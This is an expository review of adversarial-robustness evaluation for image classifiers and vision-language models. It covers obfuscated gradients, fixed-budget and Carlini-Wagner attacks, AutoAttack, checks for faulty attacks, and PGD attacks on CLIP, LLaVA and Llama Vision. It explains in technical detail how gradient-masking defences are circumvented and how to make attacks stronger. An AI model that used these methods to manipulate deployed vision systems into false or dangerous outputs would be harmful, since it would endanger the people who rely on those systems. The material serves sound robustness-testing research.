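In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

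| Defence | Dataset | Limit on change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
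| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The L2 limits are scaled by image size, so they cannot be compared with the L2 distances in the previous table. The last two defences did not obfuscate gradients, and their developers' claims held up. The developers of cascade adversarial training had already run a Carlini-Wagner attack and reported a modest 16%.

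Athalye and colleagues needed a different method for each kind of obfuscation. Thermometer encoding, which turns a pixel intensity of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000, is a step function and has no useful gradient. They used the real encoding to compute the network's prediction and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For defences with random elements, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that process the image repeatedly, which can make gradients vanish or explode, they searched over a different set of variables.

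Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the model's weights, does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

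One of these signs appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Combined with adversarial training, the defence was 80% accurate under a direct attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples transferred from another network. The improved attack lowered its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

The third sign is especially useful with Carlini-Wagner attacks, because they have no distance limit. As long as some valid image produces the target class, a success rate below 100% means the search has failed.

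### The move to fixed budgets

Most later evaluations use fixed-budget attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend claims such as "90% accuracy when no value changes by more than 0.031", which are specific and easy to test. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of iterative gradient sign, tests such a claim directly. It doesn't need to search for c, so it takes far less computation than the original L2 attack.

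PGD can also overestimate robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, as with defensive distillation, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

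The Carlini-Wagner logit difference avoids the softmax and works equally well inside a fixed-budget attack. Croce and Hein compared it with cross-entropy and with their own difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Z_y − the highest other logit) / (the highest logit − the third-highest logit),

where Z_y is the logit of the correct class. For a correctly classified image with logits 6, 5 and 2, DLR is −1/4. If all the logits grow by a factor of 100, DLR stays the same, while the plain logit difference changes from −1 to −100.

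The next table gives the average accuracy of 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, halves its step size when progress slows.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit difference lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by one or two. The logit difference, which Carlini and Wagner contributed in 2016, therefore mattered more here than APGD's improved step size. DLR was only slightly better than the logit difference on average but more reliable. On individual networks, the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For L2, the choice of loss mattered little.

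AutoAttack combines APGD using cross-entropy, APGD aimed at nine target classes using a targeted form of DLR, a minimal-distortion attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The three gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack makes 5,000 queries. The tester has no settings to choose, which removes one source of error. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 networks the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

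*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that more than 120 defences on the RobustBench leaderboard have been tested with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, describe it as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

### What distances add

Minimal-distortion results from one set of runs are enough to plot accuracy against distance for every budget. The curve can distinguish a defence that doubles the change needed to cause a misclassification from one that has no effect on it, even when both have zero accuracy at the usual limit. It can also show that one defence is better against small changes and another against large ones.

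To test a defence at one perturbation limit, a single run of a fixed-budget attack is simpler than a Carlini-Wagner attack and spends no computation on shrinking perturbations that already succeed. To plot accuracy across a range of perturbation sizes, newer minimum-norm attacks need much less computation than the original Carlini-Wagner search.

### Faults in the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic checks for six faults that can make a gradient-based attack fail. They designed the checks for fixed-budget attacks, but most also apply to a Carlini-Wagner attack.

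| Fault | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or zero | Computing it gives an error or exactly zero | Use the logits, or approximate the layer that causes the problem |
| The gradient is noisy | The loss varies by at least 10% on average within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws or nearby images |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier image fooled the model but the final one does not | Keep the best image found |
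| The search stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the attacked copy but not the full model | Include every component in the loss |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, most of which were already known to have flawed evaluations, using 100 test images for each. In the original tests, the defences kept accuracies between 32% and 95%. Repairing the attacks lowered all of them to 9% or less. For defensive distillation, taking gradients from the logits instead of the softmax reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%.

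A defence can appear robust because the attack used to test it ran for too few steps. Carlini and Wagner's original L2 attack ran up to 20 rounds of 10,000 steps. PGD needs far fewer, but Pintor and colleagues cite two defences that their developers tested with only 7 and 10 PGD steps. One of these, a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions, kept 48% accuracy after 10 steps and none after 100.

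Running an attack for many steps does not guarantee a good search. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss often levels off after a few iterations at a poor value that depends on the step size. A tester should therefore vary both the step size and the number of steps, and check that the results stop changing.

A Carlini-Wagner attack can fail because the tester tried too small a range of c. In the two-feature example, c has to reach 0.2 for the attack to succeed. A search that starts at 0.001 and doubles c after each failure reaches only 0.016 on its fifth attempt, which closes 8% of the gap. If the tester stops there, the attack fails even though a change of length 0.316 would be enough. The tester can expose this fault by extending the range of c until the attack succeeds on every image.

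If c is too large, the attack returns examples that are farther from the original input than necessary. The success rate does not measure this distance, so the tester also has to check whether smaller values of c give shorter distances.

One of the seven defences compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its developers attacked the network without the compression step, then tried the resulting images on the full system. In a reconstruction by Pintor and colleagues, the full system kept 74% accuracy under this test. Accuracy was still at least 51% with APGD run in the same way, but fell to 1% under an attack that approximated the compression step's gradient. A stronger standard attack therefore does not replace an attack designed for the defence.

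Low-confidence examples (κ = 0) make this fault worse, because even slight processing can push them back across the class boundary. In the detector study, blurring restored the correct class for 80% of these examples. Attacking the blur and the network together removed this apparent protection without increasing the distance.

The evaluation in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) has a related limitation. The models first recognise attributes, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign, and then infer the class. Chen and Zhao ran PGD and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on the attribute recogniser, usually against one attribute at a time. On images of five digits whose sum is the class, their improved model remained more than 80% accurate under PGD with ε = 0.11. Their results show that the model can tolerate an error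 in one attribute, but an attacker who wants a wrong sum would use gradients of the final class and could change several digits. Accuracy fell when Chen and Zhao attacked more digits at once.

A minimal-distortion attack can eventually turn almost any image into the target class, so a 100% success rate is not very informative unless the tester also reports the distances. An average distance that leaves out failures can also mislead. If the tester plots success rate against distance, treating each failure as a distance beyond the end of the curve keeps those images in the result.

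Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image of the search even when an earlier image had fooled the model and the last one had not. On one defence, this happened for 33% of the images. The same mistake would be serious in a Carlini-Wagner attack, which can cross the decision boundary many times while searching for a smaller perturbation.

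Neither passing all six checks nor failing one proves whether a model is robust. Six published defences, most of them from RobustBench, failed the check for a stuck search because APGD without a distance limit could not fool each of them on two to ten of the ten images tested. This casts doubt on their reported accuracy but does not show that closer adversarial examples exist within the usual limit of 8/255.

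### Tests on vision-language models

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, scores how well an image matches a written description. Given one description per class, it works as a classifier with the scores as logits, so a tester can use the Carlini-Wagner penalty unchanged.

In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and a variant called DiffCLIP with PGD, AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner attack. They describe PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks with ε of at most 8/255 as typical settings, which treats Carlini-Wagner as a fixed-budget attack. DiffCLIP computes two attention maps, then subtracts λ times the second from the first. If the two maps have gradients of equal size and λ is 0.8, the gradient of the result is 0.2 times that size when the two gradients point the same way and 1.8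 times that size when they point in opposite directions.

PGD generally succeeded at least as often on DiffCLIP as on CLIP, with the largest differences on datasets with few classes. In separate image classifiers, stacking more layers of the kind DiffCLIP uses gave some protection against small perturbations, but the protection faded as the perturbation limit ε increased. A test at a single ε could therefore make either design look more robust, while testing across a range of ε would show where their ranking changes.

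*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) presents a defence, CLBP, and tests it with the Carlini-Wagner logit difference under an L∞ limit of 1/255. CLBP had the highest accuracy on all eight datasets, on average 10.0 percentage points above the strongest competing method. However, the limit is very small, about the size of the average change that was enough to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier in 2016, so the result gives little information about larger changes.

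Other tests of CLBP suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on the attacker's effort. When PGD restarts increased from one to eight, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 54.9% on pictures of pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures. Accuracy fell with every increase in restarts, so the figures for eight restarts are best read as upper limits.

CLBP also has a random element, so the researchers ran a version of PGD that averages over four random draws. Accuracy was 73.14% on pictures of objects and 28.72% on textures, well above a rival defence's. They concluded that gradient obfuscation does not explain the improvement. But four draws is a small number. Athalye and colleagues used ten at each step against stochastic activation pruning, and Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 samples against a defence with very noisy gradients. Increasing the number of draws until accuracy stops falling would give stronger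 evidence.

Models that write free-form answers are harder to compare with classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used untargeted PGD to attack images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, then measured how accurately the models answered questions about them. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. This smaller loss does not necessarily mean that Llama is more robust, because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

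A text-generating model produces logits for every word or word fragment it might write next, rather than for a fixed set of image classes. An attacker can apply the logit difference to each word or fragment in a chosen answer. But rewording an answer may leave it correct, while changing a single word may reverse its meaning, so the distance depends on which answers the tester counts as wrong. The distances from 2016 instead measure how far an image is from a different label on particular classifiers. They show that gradient search can find very small harmful changes, but testers cannot use them to predict how large a change would make a current vision-language model give a false or dangerous answer.
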